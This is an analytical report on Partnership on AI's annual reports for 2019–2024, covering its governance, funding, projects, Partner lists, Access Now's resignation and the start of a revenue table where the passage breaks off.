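# Partnership on AI's annual reports, 2019–2024: what they record, what they omit, and whether its industry members changed

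## What Partnership on AI is and what its annual reports contain

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco whose members include technology companies, universities, news organisations and civil society groups (nonprofit, advocacy, labour and human rights organisations). Five technology companies announced it in 2016. Its staff and members write guidelines for the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence, hold meetings and brief governments. PAI cannot make anyone follow what it publishes. For every year since 2019, it has published an annual report describing what it did, who its members were and what it thinks changed as a result.

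### Founding

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google (with its London AI company DeepMind) announced that they would create a nonprofit to advance public understanding of AI and develop best practices for the field. In their joint press release, which TelecomTV ran as *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they also promised to invite academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board. Researchers represented the companies, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as co-chairs, alongside Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon and Greg Corrado of Google, according to Conn (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, according to the web history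 *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*. Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore lists six founding companies.

The companies gave both public and commercial reasons. Google DeepMind (2016) wrote of agreeing best practices on the field's hardest ethical issues, while Herbrich hoped the partnership would "improve customer trust and benefit society" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). Horvitz later said in *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, an article by the MacArthur Foundation, one of PAI's funders, that the founders had wanted a democratic process that balanced industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society. Civil society groups had their own reason to take part. In the same article, Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS argued that companies had built social media without hearing from human rights defenders,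 and that disinformation, harassment and violence had followed.

The founders also said, according to Fortune, that PAI did not intend to lobby governments, but its policy work grew. By its 2021 report, PAI had made "encouraging policy innovation" one of its four goals, and in 2024 it counted 23 briefings for policymakers, which it describes as educational.

### Who joins and what they promise

Any company or organisation may apply at any time of year to become a Partner, PAI's word for a member, and the board must approve the application. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* requires for-profit Partners, but not universities, charities and other public-benefit members, to make a yearly charitable contribution. PAI counted 128 Partners in 16 countries in 2024, including Apple, Mastercard, the BBC, UNICEF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

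These organisations promise little that an outsider could check. The nearest thing to a shared pledge is a list of eight tenets in Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice* (2025), the report for 2024. One tenet is a commitment to open research and dialogue on the ethical and economic implications of AI. Two others are beliefs that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders and that people should be able to understand how AI systems work. The tenets use verbs such as "seek", "believe" and "strive", and none contains a deadline, a standard that a product must meet or a penalty for falling short.

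Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) describes the Partners' role more concretely, as part of a revised theory of change (an account of how PAI's activities are supposed to lead to its goals). Partners suggest topics, discuss emerging problems, give expert input on drafts, share their work with one another and take part in pilots and policy meetings. Running a pilot comes closest to adopting a guideline, but PAI does not require Partners to run one.

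PAI asks organisations to sign some of its guidance separately. In February 2023 it launched a framework for synthetic media, which is realistic video, images or audio generated or altered with AI. PAI wrote at the launch that over 50 organisations had helped to refine the framework. Ten signed on as supporters at first, and 18 had by the 2023 report. Each supporter had to write a case study of how it applied the framework, a reporting duty that ordinary membership does not carry. Signing was still voluntary, and supporters described their own conduct. A company can be a Partner in good standing without signing any of PAI's guidelines.

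### Governance and money

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from not-for-profit organisations. At the start, the board had six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy and six from the founding companies, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in a single seat. The directors approve the overall research and strategic framework, but they do not decide what a project finds or recommends, which PAI says protects results that run against the founding companies' profit interests. The board still has a say in what PAI studies, because it approves the research framework.

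The balance between the two halves also depends on how PAI classifies an organisation. PAI thanked 14 directors in *Meeting the Moment* (2024), its report for 2023. Seven came from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The others came from the BBC, the MacArthur Foundation, the University of Washington, a disarmament centre in Vienna, the AI Collaborative, the Brookings Institution and OpenAI. If all 14 served at the same time, the halves are equal only when OpenAI counts as a not-for-profit. PAI placed OpenAI under industry in its lists of Partners for 2019 and 2020, but under civil society in the list for 2023. The later label was defensible, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Still, eight of the 14 directors worked for organisations that build or sell AI.

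The six founding companies supplied PAI's first multi-year grants. PAI treats what it calls primary corporate funding as general operating support, meaning an unrestricted charitable contribution. The company receives no goods or services in return and cannot tie the money to a particular programme. Some foundations also give general support, while others fund a specific project after agreeing its intended outputs with PAI. MacArthur, for example, has given $2.6 million since 2017 for general operations and events. An older version of PAI's governance page lists MacArthur and the Ford Foundation among its philanthropic funders, and each has had a staff member on the not-for-profit half of the board.

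The word "primary" allows for exceptions. PAI announced in its 2019 report that DeepMind would fund a fellowship on diversity and inclusion. The research that followed looked at why women and minority staff leave AI teams, which DeepMind had an interest in as an employer. Nothing in PAI's reports suggests that DeepMind shaped the findings, but company money did pay for work on a chosen topic. Unrestricted giving also leaves PAI dependent on its donors, because a company that cannot direct a project can still stop giving. Companies supplied 80% of PAI's revenue in 2024.

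### The series of reports

Partnership on AI called the 2019 report its first. The latest, Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), appeared in March 2026.

| Year | Title | Published | Signatory of opening letter | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Building a Connected Community for Responsible AI | 30 January 2020 | Terah Lyons, founding executive director | Aims; work on criminal justice algorithms, visas, documentation and manipulated media; fellowships; Partner list |
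| 2020 | Charting a Course Together for Responsible AI | 12 February 2021 | Rebecca Finlay, acting executive director | Five issue areas, each with a note on impact; new statement of values; database of AI failures; Partner list |
| 2021 | Creating Impact Through Community | 2022 | Finlay, chief executive | Four goals and the work under each; what Partners do; types of funding |
| 2022 | PAI's 2022 Annual Report | 3 March 2023 | Not known | Full text not found |
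| 2023 | Meeting the Moment | 1 March 2024 | Finlay | Timeline; guidance on synthetic media, jobs and foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models); activity counts; spending in dollars; Partner list |
| 2024 | Principles to Practice | 2025 (file dated July) | Finlay | Synthetic media case studies; government citations of PAI's work; philanthropy committee; activity counts; finances in percentages; Partner list |

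The signatory changed because the leadership changed. Partnership on AI published a joint statement on Lyons's departure on 16 December 2020, and Finlay, until then a board member, took over. Finlay's letter in the 2021 report is dated 10 February 2021, the same date as her letter in the previous report, but the 2021 report describes an event held in December 2021 and has a 2022 copyright line. PAI most likely carried the old date over by mistake.

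Several searches did not find the full 2022 report. Partnership on AI (PAI) lists it on its home page, but the post announcing it, *PAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023), contains only a title and a date. PAI's dated posts are a partial substitute. In the last weeks of 2022, PAI announced tools it had developed with DeepMind for the responsible sourcing of data enrichment, the human work of labelling and judging data for AI. It also published a response to a US Federal Trade Commission proposal on commercial surveillance, news of additional Partners and a survey of AI tools for local newsrooms. These posts show what PAI did and when, but not how it summed up the year or which results it put first.

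The surviving reports are also harder to compare because they differ in form. PAI arranged the first two by subject, such as fairness or media, and the 2021 report by goal. For 2023 and 2024, it added pages of activity counts. It reported spending $8 million in 2023, divided into three categories, but for 2024 it gave only each category's share of spending.

### Reading an annual report as evidence

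An annual report is an organisation's account of itself, written for people whose support it wants to keep. PAI's reports close with thanks to funders and Partners, and the early ones also appeal directly for support. Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020), which contains the full 2019 report, ends with an invitation to apply for membership and a section on what further philanthropic money could pay for. Most of the praise in the reports comes from people connected to PAI. In the 2023 report, Joelle Pineau of Meta calls PAI's leadership on foundation models "invaluable". She was vice-chair of PAI's board, as the caption states, so her praise is not independent.

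No outside body checks the claims in an annual report like this before it is published. PAI marked the 2019 revenue figure as projected and warned in the 2020 report that its financial figures had "not yet been audited". PAI can also leave things out. Access Now, a digital rights group, is on the 2019 list of Partners but not the 2020 list, and PAI did not mention the group's resignation in the 2020 report. An annual report is therefore good evidence that a paper exists or a meeting took place, because readers could easily expose a false claim of that kind. It is weaker evidence of influence, and the lack of any mention of a failure does not prove that none occurred.

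US law also requires most nonprofits to file Form 990, a yearly tax return that gives revenue, spending and senior pay. An officer signs it under penalties of perjury, and anyone may inspect it. PAI's chief operations and people officer signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports revenue of $9,023,889 and spending of $8,372,133 for the year, whereas the annual report gives only percentages. Programme spending is 76% of the total on the return, but the annual report puts programmes, research and policy at 80%. Different categories may explain the gap, but the return is the safer source for financial figures.

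The return gives much less detail about PAI's work. It describes the programmes in a few lines and lists five "current" focus areas, the same five as in the 2020 annual report, although PAI counted seven in its 2024 annual report. Whoever completed the return seems to have reused old wording. A reader who wants to know what PAI did has to read the annual reports and check them against other sources.

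An output is something PAI produces, such as a guideline, a database, a meeting or the synthetic media framework. A change in practice is something a company does differently because of PAI's work, and PAI has named such changes as a goal since its 2021 report. For example, it would be a change in practice if a video platform began labeling AI-generated clips and would not have done so without the framework. Establishing such a change requires knowing what the company did before and after, and why it changed.

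PAI's yearly counts do not show whether companies changed their practices, because a company could download and endorse PAI's resources without working any differently. Under the heading of changes in practice, the figures for 2024 are seven areas of focus, 27 new resources and more than 5,000 downloads. For 2023, PAI also counted over 40 supporters or endorsers of its new resources, which at least records a public act by someone outside its staff. The reports do describe some individual cases, such as OpenAI's commitment to PAI's guidelines on data enrichment.

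## What the reports say PAI did and learned

PAI started with particular uses of AI, such as risk scores in American courts, and moved over six years towards general guidance for companies and advice to governments.

### Criminal justice, 2019–2020

PAI's account of its 2019 work begins with a report on risk-assessment tools in US criminal justice. These statistical programs score defendants and prisoners, typically on their chance of being arrested again, and courts and parole boards use the scores when deciding whom to hold. PAI found the tools immature and called for baseline requirements that they should meet before any further use. It also reprinted a comment by Bloomberg journalist Jeremy Kahn, who took from the study that many places had no adequate rules on how much weight a judge should give a score. Kahn's article shows that the study reached the press, but PAI names no court, state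 or software vendor that adopted the requirements.

In April 2020 PAI applied the same criticism to a decision that officials were making at the time. A month earlier, Attorney General William Barr had issued a memo with six factors for choosing which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. One was the prisoner's score on PATTERN, a tool that predicts the risk of rearrest. Barr wrote that prisoners who scored above "minimum" should not have priority. PAI pointed out in the 2020 report that an earlier version of PATTERN had given the minimum score to 30% of white men but only 7% of African American men.

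In its brief, PAI objected that the data behind PATTERN carried racial bias, so using the scores would probably widen the racial gap in who went home. Its second objection would hold even if the data were unbiased. PATTERN's designers built it to predict arrests, which are not the same as crimes, and a forecast of arrests in ordinary life is little help in predicting what someone will do while confined at home in a pandemic.

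The brief is the most confrontational work in the annual reports, because PAI opposed a named official's policy that was then in force. The 2020 report does not record whether the Justice Department responded. PAI described the brief as part of continuing work on racial bias in criminal justice tools, but its reports for 2021, 2023 and 2024 contain no further project on the subject and do not explain why.

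### Documentation and the AI Incident Database

The longest-running project in PAI's reports is ABOUT ML, which concerns written documentation of how developers built a machine learning system and how people should use it. In 2020 PAI said it aimed to make such documentation an industry-wide norm. It published a revised reference document in September 2021, with reading plans for different users and an online library of resources. In January 2023 it published the results of a pilot with the UN's humanitarian coordination office, and it counted three pilot reports among its work for 2024. This is a sensible order for developing a standard, but five years after the start PAI was still reporting pilots, and none of its annual reports gives the number of companies documenting their systems this way.

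ABOUT ML received its strongest outside recognition early, and PAI misdescribed it. PAI wrote in its 2020 report that the "National Security Council" had cited ABOUT ML in recommendations to Congress, as a model for government agencies. The link leads to a document by the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary advisory body that could not direct any agency. The council is the president's forum for security policy. The citation still mattered, but a reader who did not follow the link would think the White House had endorsed PAI's work.

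In November 2020, PAI launched the AI Incident Database, a searchable collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It opened with more than 1,000 reports. PAI's researchers had looked for an overview of such failures and found none, although aviation authorities had long kept one for their own field. PAI gave the example of a product manager who searches for "translate" before launching a translation service and finds Incident 72, in which a man was reportedly arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

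A representative of XPRIZE, a Partner that runs innovation prizes, was the database's steward, so PAI did not run it alone. Anyone can use it without joining PAI or endorsing anything, which gives it a wider possible audience than most of PAI's guidance. The reports for 2021, 2023 and 2024 do not mention the database, so they do not show whether it grew or who used it.

### Risky research and shared prosperity

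In two papers published in May 2021, PAI asked AI developers to take responsibility for effects outside their own laboratories. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2021*, a web summary, lists the first as *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. That paper dealt with the harm that published research can do through misuse or accident, and made six recommendations to three groups in the research world on how to anticipate it. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* backed the paper in an editorial, praising its "timely advice" and pointing to the journal's own new requirement for ethical impact statements on certain papers.

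That requirement changed how the journal worked, but PAI does not show that it caused the change. The journal had also contributed to the paper its editorial praised, so the editorial is better evidence that PAI had found willing collaborators than that it had persuaded anyone.

The second paper, *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, observed that people usually expect workers to adjust to automation, and proposed putting the duty on companies instead. Companies would have to meet "shared prosperity targets", which PAI defined as verifiable criteria for supporting the future of workers. The targets were meant to steer companies away from automating human tasks and towards tools that make workers more productive and their jobs safer. PAI wrote in its 2021 report that it was developing the targets.

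In June 2023, Partnership on AI published its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, with two tools and 13 endorsements. The guidelines help companies, labour organisers and policymakers assess how an AI system might affect jobs. Such an assessment can be useful, but a company cannot fail it as it could fail a target. Partnership on AI did not explain in the 2023 report what had happened to the targets. It planned to increase adoption of the guidelines in 2024, but the report for that year gives no adoption figure and describes work on data supply chains instead.

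To check whether an algorithm treats groups of people differently, a developer usually needs to know who belongs to which group, but collecting that information can expose those people to harm. PAI described this trade-off in a white paper in December 2021. Two years later, it returned to it in a paper with Apple on whether newer privacy techniques could help. These included federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to make individuals hard to identify. Apple had close ties to PAI, as one of its staff had become chair of PAI's board that year.

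### What can be recovered from 2022

Two pieces of work from 2022 help fill the gap left by the missing report. In late summer, PAI sought public comments on a third draft of its *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), a set of guidelines for people who build, create or share synthetic media. The draft followed several months of feedback, and comments were due by 9 September. When PAI launched the finished guidance in February 2023, it called it a framework. That sounds less binding than a code of conduct, although PAI had already described the draft as a suite of guidelines.

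PAI also started preparing its guide for newsrooms in 2022. It posted a survey of AI tools that December, a draft guide for comment in August 2023, and the final version in November. The guide gives news organisations ten steps for finding, buying and using AI tools, and weighs savings on tedious work such as transcription against the risk of spreading false information. PAI does not report how many newsrooms have used it.

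### Advice to governments

PAI advised governments from the beginning. In 2019 it recommended visa policies that would let AI researchers move more easily between countries, and in 2021 it answered two US government requests for information on new AI projects. The work became more organised in October 2023, when PAI held its first Policy Forum as part of the AI Fringe, a programme of events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The forum drew 17 government participants from 10 countries. A second forum, in New York in September 2024, drew 18 from eight countries.

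PAI's first policy report, also from 2024, compared the documentation that eight policy frameworks for foundation models require from developers, and looked for requirements that might be incompatible. ABOUT ML had also dealt with documentation, but this report approached it from the perspective of government policy. A company that faces several incompatible sets of requirements is less likely to settle on one good practice.

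The main evidence of influence on governments is a list of citations in the 2024 report. Partnership on AI links to seven documents from five US agencies:

- three from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- one from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)
- one each from the Department of Labor, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID)

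Two of the three NIST documents were drafts for public comment. Finlay wrote in her opening letter that the OECD had also noted PAI's guidance, but the list contains no OECD document.

The list does not show what the agencies took from PAI. A citation can mean that an agency adopted a recommendation, or only that it acknowledged a comment in a footnote, and PAI quotes none of the passages. At least two of the listed documents cover subjects on which PAI had responded to a consultation. PAI posted a response to NTIA on openly available models in March 2024, and the list includes an NTIA report on open models. In April it posted a response to USAID on a global AI research agenda, and the list includes the State Department's *Global AI Research Agenda*. These citations show at least that PAI took part in the discussion. Determining whether it changed the outcome would require comparing its comments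 with the agencies' drafts and final texts.

### How PAI measured its success

In 2019 PAI mostly counted activities, such as 25 workshops in eight cities. The next year it added a note headed "impact" to each of its five issue areas, but most of these notes also describe activities. The labour note, for instance, describes 23 thinkers meeting online and identifying topics for study. The citation by the national security commission is the clearest case in these notes of someone outside PAI acting on its work.

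PAI set itself more demanding goals in 2021. Its new theory of change had four: creating community, informing the public, encouraging policy innovation and fostering changes in practice. PAI defined the last as changes by Partners in all sectors and by broader communities, and it included "measure" and "report" among its own tasks. But in its web summary for that year, PAI listed only papers and tools under changes in practice. Two of them, the shared prosperity agenda and the December paper on fairness, appear in the full report under policy innovation instead, which suggests that the goals were of little use for classifying results.

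By 2023 PAI had attached numbers to the goal. These are its figures for changes in practice in the last two reports of the period:

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of focus | 6 | 7 |
| New resources | 6 | 27 |
| Downloads | 6,600+ (new resources) | 5,000+ (all PAI resources) |
| Supporters or endorsers of new resources | 40+ | No figure |

The first three rows measure output and interest. Only the count of supporters measures commitment, and it probably covers signatures rather than separate organisations. PAI reported 18 supporters for its synthetic media framework, more than 10 endorsements for its guidance on foundation models and 13 for the shared prosperity guidelines. These add up to at least 41, which matches the published figure, so an organisation that signed two documents may be counted twice.

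The download figures for 2023 and 2024 cannot be compared directly. For 2023, PAI counted downloads of that year's new resources, which averaged about 1,100 each. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024* gives a lower total for "PAI resources", a wider category, even though PAI released more than four times as many new resources that year. Interest may have fallen, more people may have read the material online, or PAI may have changed what it counts as a resource, since it published 16 short case studies in 2024. PAI does not explain the new wording or the missing count of supporters. The text of Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* contains no figures for downloads or endorsements.

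Readers also cannot compare a project's results with its cost, because Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2026) lists all $6,385,283 of the year's programme spending under one heading, "general programs".

### What became of early plans

In its 2019 report, PAI said it planned to work with Partners on two benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. One would test the detection of fake video, and the other would test resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. PAI took part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge and drew six recommendations from it, but it reported no result on adversarial examples. In October 2020 it announced a benchmark for a different problem, training AI agents to avoid destructive behaviour in a simulated environment. Benchmarks do not appear in its reports for 2021, 2023 or 2024.

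The three fellowships that PAI planned for 2020 went better:

- **Diversity and inclusion.** PAI hired a fellow in July 2020. By the end of 2021 Jeffrey Brown had published three articles based on interviews with more than 40 current and former technology workers, though the full study was still to come.
- **Media manipulation.** PAI's collaboration with First Draft, a nonprofit working against disinformation, produced 12 design principles for labelling manipulated media in June 2020.
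- **Community engagement.** PAI began a project on how AI developers communicate with the communities they affect. It then created the post of head of inclusive research and design in November 2021 and launched a Global Task Force for Inclusive AI in 2023.

PAI could run the fellowships by raising money and hiring people. The shared prosperity targets were harder because companies would have had to accept a test they could fail.

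### Errors in the reports

Most of the mistakes in the reports are small and do not favour PAI. The 2023 report dates the White House's Summit for Democracy to March on one page and May on another. PAI posted about the event on 30 March 2023, so March is correct. The same report's timeline lists 14 experts on the new policy steering committee, but its page of yearly figures appears to give 17.

The web version of the 2024 report lists the new board member Premkumar Natarajan twice, once correctly under Capital One, a bank, and once under the ACLU. The second entry could lead readers to count him as a civil society representative. Finlay wrote that year that PAI had connected with more than 1,000 experts, while the page of figures lists 936 participants at its meetings. The two numbers may cover different activities.

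### Stated lessons

Lyons, the founding executive director, promised in her letter for 2019 that PAI would share "what lessons about inclusive dialogue we learn along the way". PAI came closest to doing so in its 2020 report, which describes a workshop on explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a model produced a result. PAI had learned from interviews in 2019 that organisations mostly used these methods to help engineers find faults in a model, and seldom to inform the people it affected. In February 2020 it therefore brought developers, designers, policymakers and legal experts together for a day, in groups of five or six, with a staff member guiding each discussion.

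The groups arrived with different definitions of explainability but found that most referred to the setting in which people use a model, the people with a stake in it, the purpose of the explanation and the need to simplify the model so that people can understand it. PAI took this as support for the view that abstract measures of explainability are unlikely to work on their own. The finding is useful, but it is about explanations, and PAI drew no conclusion about how to run an inclusive discussion. Its description of the participants mentions no one from the communities that such systems affect.

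Later reports contain even less of this kind. In the 2021 report, Finlay wrote that strategic planning had taught her "how passionate our Partners are" about building an inclusive AI community. Some changes that year suggest earlier difficulties. PAI revised its process, partly to define its relationship with Partners more clearly, and reorganised the ABOUT ML document to make it easier to read. It presented both as improvements and did not say what had gone wrong. In 2025 it set up an outside council of researchers to advise on the independence and rigour of its work, again without describing a problem the council was meant to solve.

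PAI's reports for 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024 name no failed projects, missed targets or abandoned plans. Readers can learn only by comparing one year's report with the next that the work on criminal justice stopped, the benchmark for adversarial examples never appeared, and the shared prosperity targets became guidelines.

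## Who joined, who left and who paid

PAI's reports for 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024 list its Partners by name, so readers can see who joined and left. Readers can similarly check PAI's finances in its tax returns.

### Counting the Partners

In her letter for 2019, Lyons wrote that PAI had grown to "over one hundred" Partners, but the same report lists only 94. The 2020 report gives a total of 98 and lists 98 names. The stated totals suggest that PAI shrank slightly, but the lists show a gain of four.

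| Year | Total PAI gave | Names printed | Companies | Academic | Nonprofit or civil society | Media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 100 | 94 | 23 | 21 | 50 | No category |
| 2020 | 98 | 98 | 17 | 26 | 52 | 3 |
| 2021 | 95 | No text list | 15 | 24 | 53 | 3 |
| 2023 | 119 | 119 | 19 | 26 | 74 | No category |
| 2024 | 128 | 118 | Not divided | Not divided | Not divided | Not divided |
| 2025 | Not given | 141 | Not divided | Not divided | Not divided | Not divided |

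Companies fell from 24% of the named Partners in 2019 to 16% in 2023. The sector figures for 2021 are sums of the counts that Partnership on AI gave for each continent.

Partnership on AI (PAI) had 119 Partners in 2023 and welcomed 17 more in 2024, which would make 136. Its 2024 total was 128, so at least eight Partners must have left or been removed. PAI announced the 17 arrivals in its 2024 report but mentioned no departures.

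The 2024 list does not show who the eight were, because it is ten names short of PAI's own total. Nine Partners from 2023 are missing from it: the Ford, MacArthur, MetLife and Surdna foundations, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit Meedan, and the companies Inflection.ai, McKinsey and Samsung. Some of them were still involved with PAI. Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation joined the board that year, and Surdna's president gave the keynote at PAI's philanthropy forum.

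Partnership on AI (PAI) most likely left ten existing Partners, eight of them grant-makers, off its 2024 list by mistake. The list in its 2025 report has 141 names, which is 128 plus the 13 Partners that PAI welcomed that year. Twenty-three of the names were not on the 2024 list. Six of these are the foundations and nonprofits that had disappeared from it. Four more are Google.org, the Annie E. Casey Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Skoll Foundation, which all had someone on PAI's philanthropy committee in 2024. The remaining 13 match the number of new Partners.

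If so, only Inflection.ai, McKinsey and Samsung had left since the 2023 list, and PAI gave no reason for their departures. That would also mean only 12 organisations had joined, five fewer than PAI announced. PAI may have counted some existing Partners as new, or some newcomers may have left within the year.

### Who counts as civil society

PAI's civil society group grew from 52 organisations in 2020 to 74 in 2023, partly because PAI changed which organisations it counted in the group. For example, it moved OpenAI there from the industry group, though it still referred to "AI-developing companies like Adobe and OpenAI" when introducing the synthetic media case studies in its 2024 report. The 2023 civil society group also includes the four grant-making foundations, two of which, Ford and MacArthur, have funded PAI.

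Other organisations also changed category. The Allen Institute for AI and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were listed as academic Partners in 2020 and civil society Partners in 2023, while the German research institute Fraunhofer IAO moved from the nonprofit group to the academic one. The BBC was listed as a nonprofit in 2019 and a media Partner in 2020. It is missing from the 2023 list, although a BBC director was then vice-chair of PAI's board and the BBC supported the synthetic media framework. It was listed again in 2024, so its absence looks like another mistake.

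Most of the growth was still real. More than 20 of the 74 organisations were not on the 2020 list under any heading, and only four of those were foundations. The others include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Internet Archive and Data Privacy Brazil. The figure of 74 is misleading mainly if it is read as a count of groups independent of both the AI industry and PAI's funders.

### The departures of 2020

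Eleven organisations on the 2019 list are missing from the 2020 list. Four were nonprofits: Access Now, Amnesty International, the British think tank Doteveryone and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. The other seven were companies: Baidu, Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce. PAI lost almost a third of its 23 companies in a year. Total membership still rose because PAI added 15 organisations, but only two of them, Adobe and Essence Global, were industry Partners.

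Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in October 2018, when PAI had over 70 members, according to TechNode's *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group* (2018). In its announcement, PAI said it had become "a little more global, and even more diverse". By June 2020 Baidu had let its membership lapse. Lyons said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, according to a Wired article excerpted on Slashdot (2020). Baidu said it was discussing renewal.

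Cost alone is a weak explanation for Baidu's departure. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated from PAI's projected revenue that each company paid a low to middling six-figure sum, while Baidu's 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion. Wired also quoted Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who said that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. That makes a political motive plausible, but neither Baidu nor PAI confirmed one, and companies sometimes cut small budget items in a bad year. Baidu is not on the lists for 2023, 2024 or 2025.

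Access Now announced its own departure, but PAI did not explain the others. A name can disappear from the lists because an organisation closed, was bought, stopped paying or lost interest. Some of those that left stayed on good terms with PAI. Christina Colclough, then a director at UNI Global Union, praised PAI in the 2019 report. The federation was no longer listed a year later, but PAI welcomed Colclough to its board in 2025. Salesforce never returned to the printed lists, but one of its executives sits on a PAI committee on business uses of AI and praised the committee's work in the 2025 report.

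Amnesty International's departure is the hardest to interpret. It had campaigned for bans on facial recognition, and it disappeared from the list in the same year that Access Now resigned over that issue. But the ACLU had campaigned for bans too, and it was still a Partner in 2025. Without a statement from Amnesty, its absence is not evidence of a protest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also supported bans, was still listed as a Partner in the 2020 report but had left by 2023, as had Accenture, SoftBank and the New York Times. PAI gave no reasons for these departures either.

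### Access Now's resignation

Access Now joined PAI around autumn 2019. In its announcement, Access Now wrote that it wanted to help set evidence-based policies and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harm to human rights. It saw ethical principles as only a first step and argued that governments also had to enforce existing law and adopt new, binding safeguards. It also wanted a balanced mix of business and civil society representatives. PAI could not bind its members, so it was poorly suited to Access Now's aims from the start.

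In October 2020, Access Now published its letter of resignation. The group wrote that it had learned from its peers and valued the discussions, but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". It had joined to influence how companies behave, but wrote that it had not seen PAI change "the attitude of member companies" or get them to consult civil society systematically.

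Access Now also complained in its letter that PAI's publications were of no use for its own priorities because members disagreed so widely. It wanted companies and governments to assess the effects of AI on human rights and to accept limits they would not cross. It opposed approaches that start from ethics or from weighing risks, as well as "sandboxing", in which regulators let companies test products under supervision. Above all, it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that makes mass surveillance possible. Access Now concluded that PAI's work was incompatible with these positions.

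VentureBeat (2020) reported that PAI had published an educational resource on facial recognition that year but had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Among its members, the ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology. In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice, both companies had announced that they would temporarily stop selling it to US police. PAI was very unlikely to call for a ban through a process that sought agreement among all these members.

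Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI decides case by case where it can have the most effect and is not always in the best position to take a stance. That is a reasonable rule for a small organisation. But six months earlier, PAI had publicly opposed a government department's use of PATTERN in federal prisons, and that department was not a member. A stance on facial recognition would have cost two of PAI's founding companies business. These two cases fit the suspicion that PAI avoids positions that hurt its funders, but they are too few to establish it.

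Lyons responded to the charge that companies had not changed by saying that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said the groundwork was already showing results in "some of the incremental choices that our corporate members have made", and cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge as evidence. She also said that PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies, so nobody outside PAI can check this claim.

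The two accounts partly agree. Access Now saw no change in a year of membership, and Lyons conceded that PAI would need more time to "really meaningfully move the needle". They disagreed about whether more time would bring change. Access Now had a reason to criticize PAI, because it was campaigning for a ban that PAI would not support, and its letter names no company and describes no particular meeting. But it had observed PAI as a member, and it gave up its membership to make the criticism.

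Access Now's complaint about civil society concerned influence, which membership shares do not measure. Nonprofits made up 53% of the named Partners in both 2019 and 2020, and by 2023 the civil society share was 62%, but companies can pay little attention to a group even as it grows. VentureBeat noted that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders could not tell whose views had prevailed.

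Four months after a Partner resigned over the lack of consensus, Finlay opened the 2020 report by praising PAI's "successes in consensus-building, alignment, and collaboration". She also said that the year had been hard but was in many ways "bringing our community closer together than ever". Ten other Partners were no longer listed, but PAI did not mention any disagreement in the report.

### The change of leadership

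PAI announced Lyons's departure two months after Access Now's. Lyons and Horvitz (2020) wrote in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* that Lyons would step down on 31 January 2021. Lyons cited a new opportunity and time for personal commitments. Horvitz thanked her for three years of service and wrote that she would announce her plans later. Neither mentioned Access Now, and no available evidence connects the two departures.

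Finlay, who took over as acting director, had been a vice-president at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, itself a Partner. The board promised a global search for a permanent director, and Finlay held the permanent position by the time of the 2021 report.

The turnover went well beyond the top job. *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page on the website of the news organisation ProPublica, lists the officers and best-paid staff named in PAI's tax returns. Eight staff members appear for 2020. Five of them, including the director of policy and the head of fairness, transparency and accountability, are missing for 2021, and all eight are missing by 2023. Some may have taken a pay cut or changed roles, but most had probably left. PAI's criminal justice work was part of the fairness programme, so the loss of that programme's head may help explain why the work ended.

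### Revenue and spending

In the 2019 report, PAI gave its revenue as $7.25 million for 2017, $10.53 million for 2018 and a projected $8.14 million for 2019. The first two figures are within $300,000 of those on its tax returns, but the projection was about $2 million too high.

These are the figures from PAI's returns, in millions of dollars, as ProPublica gives them:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
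|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
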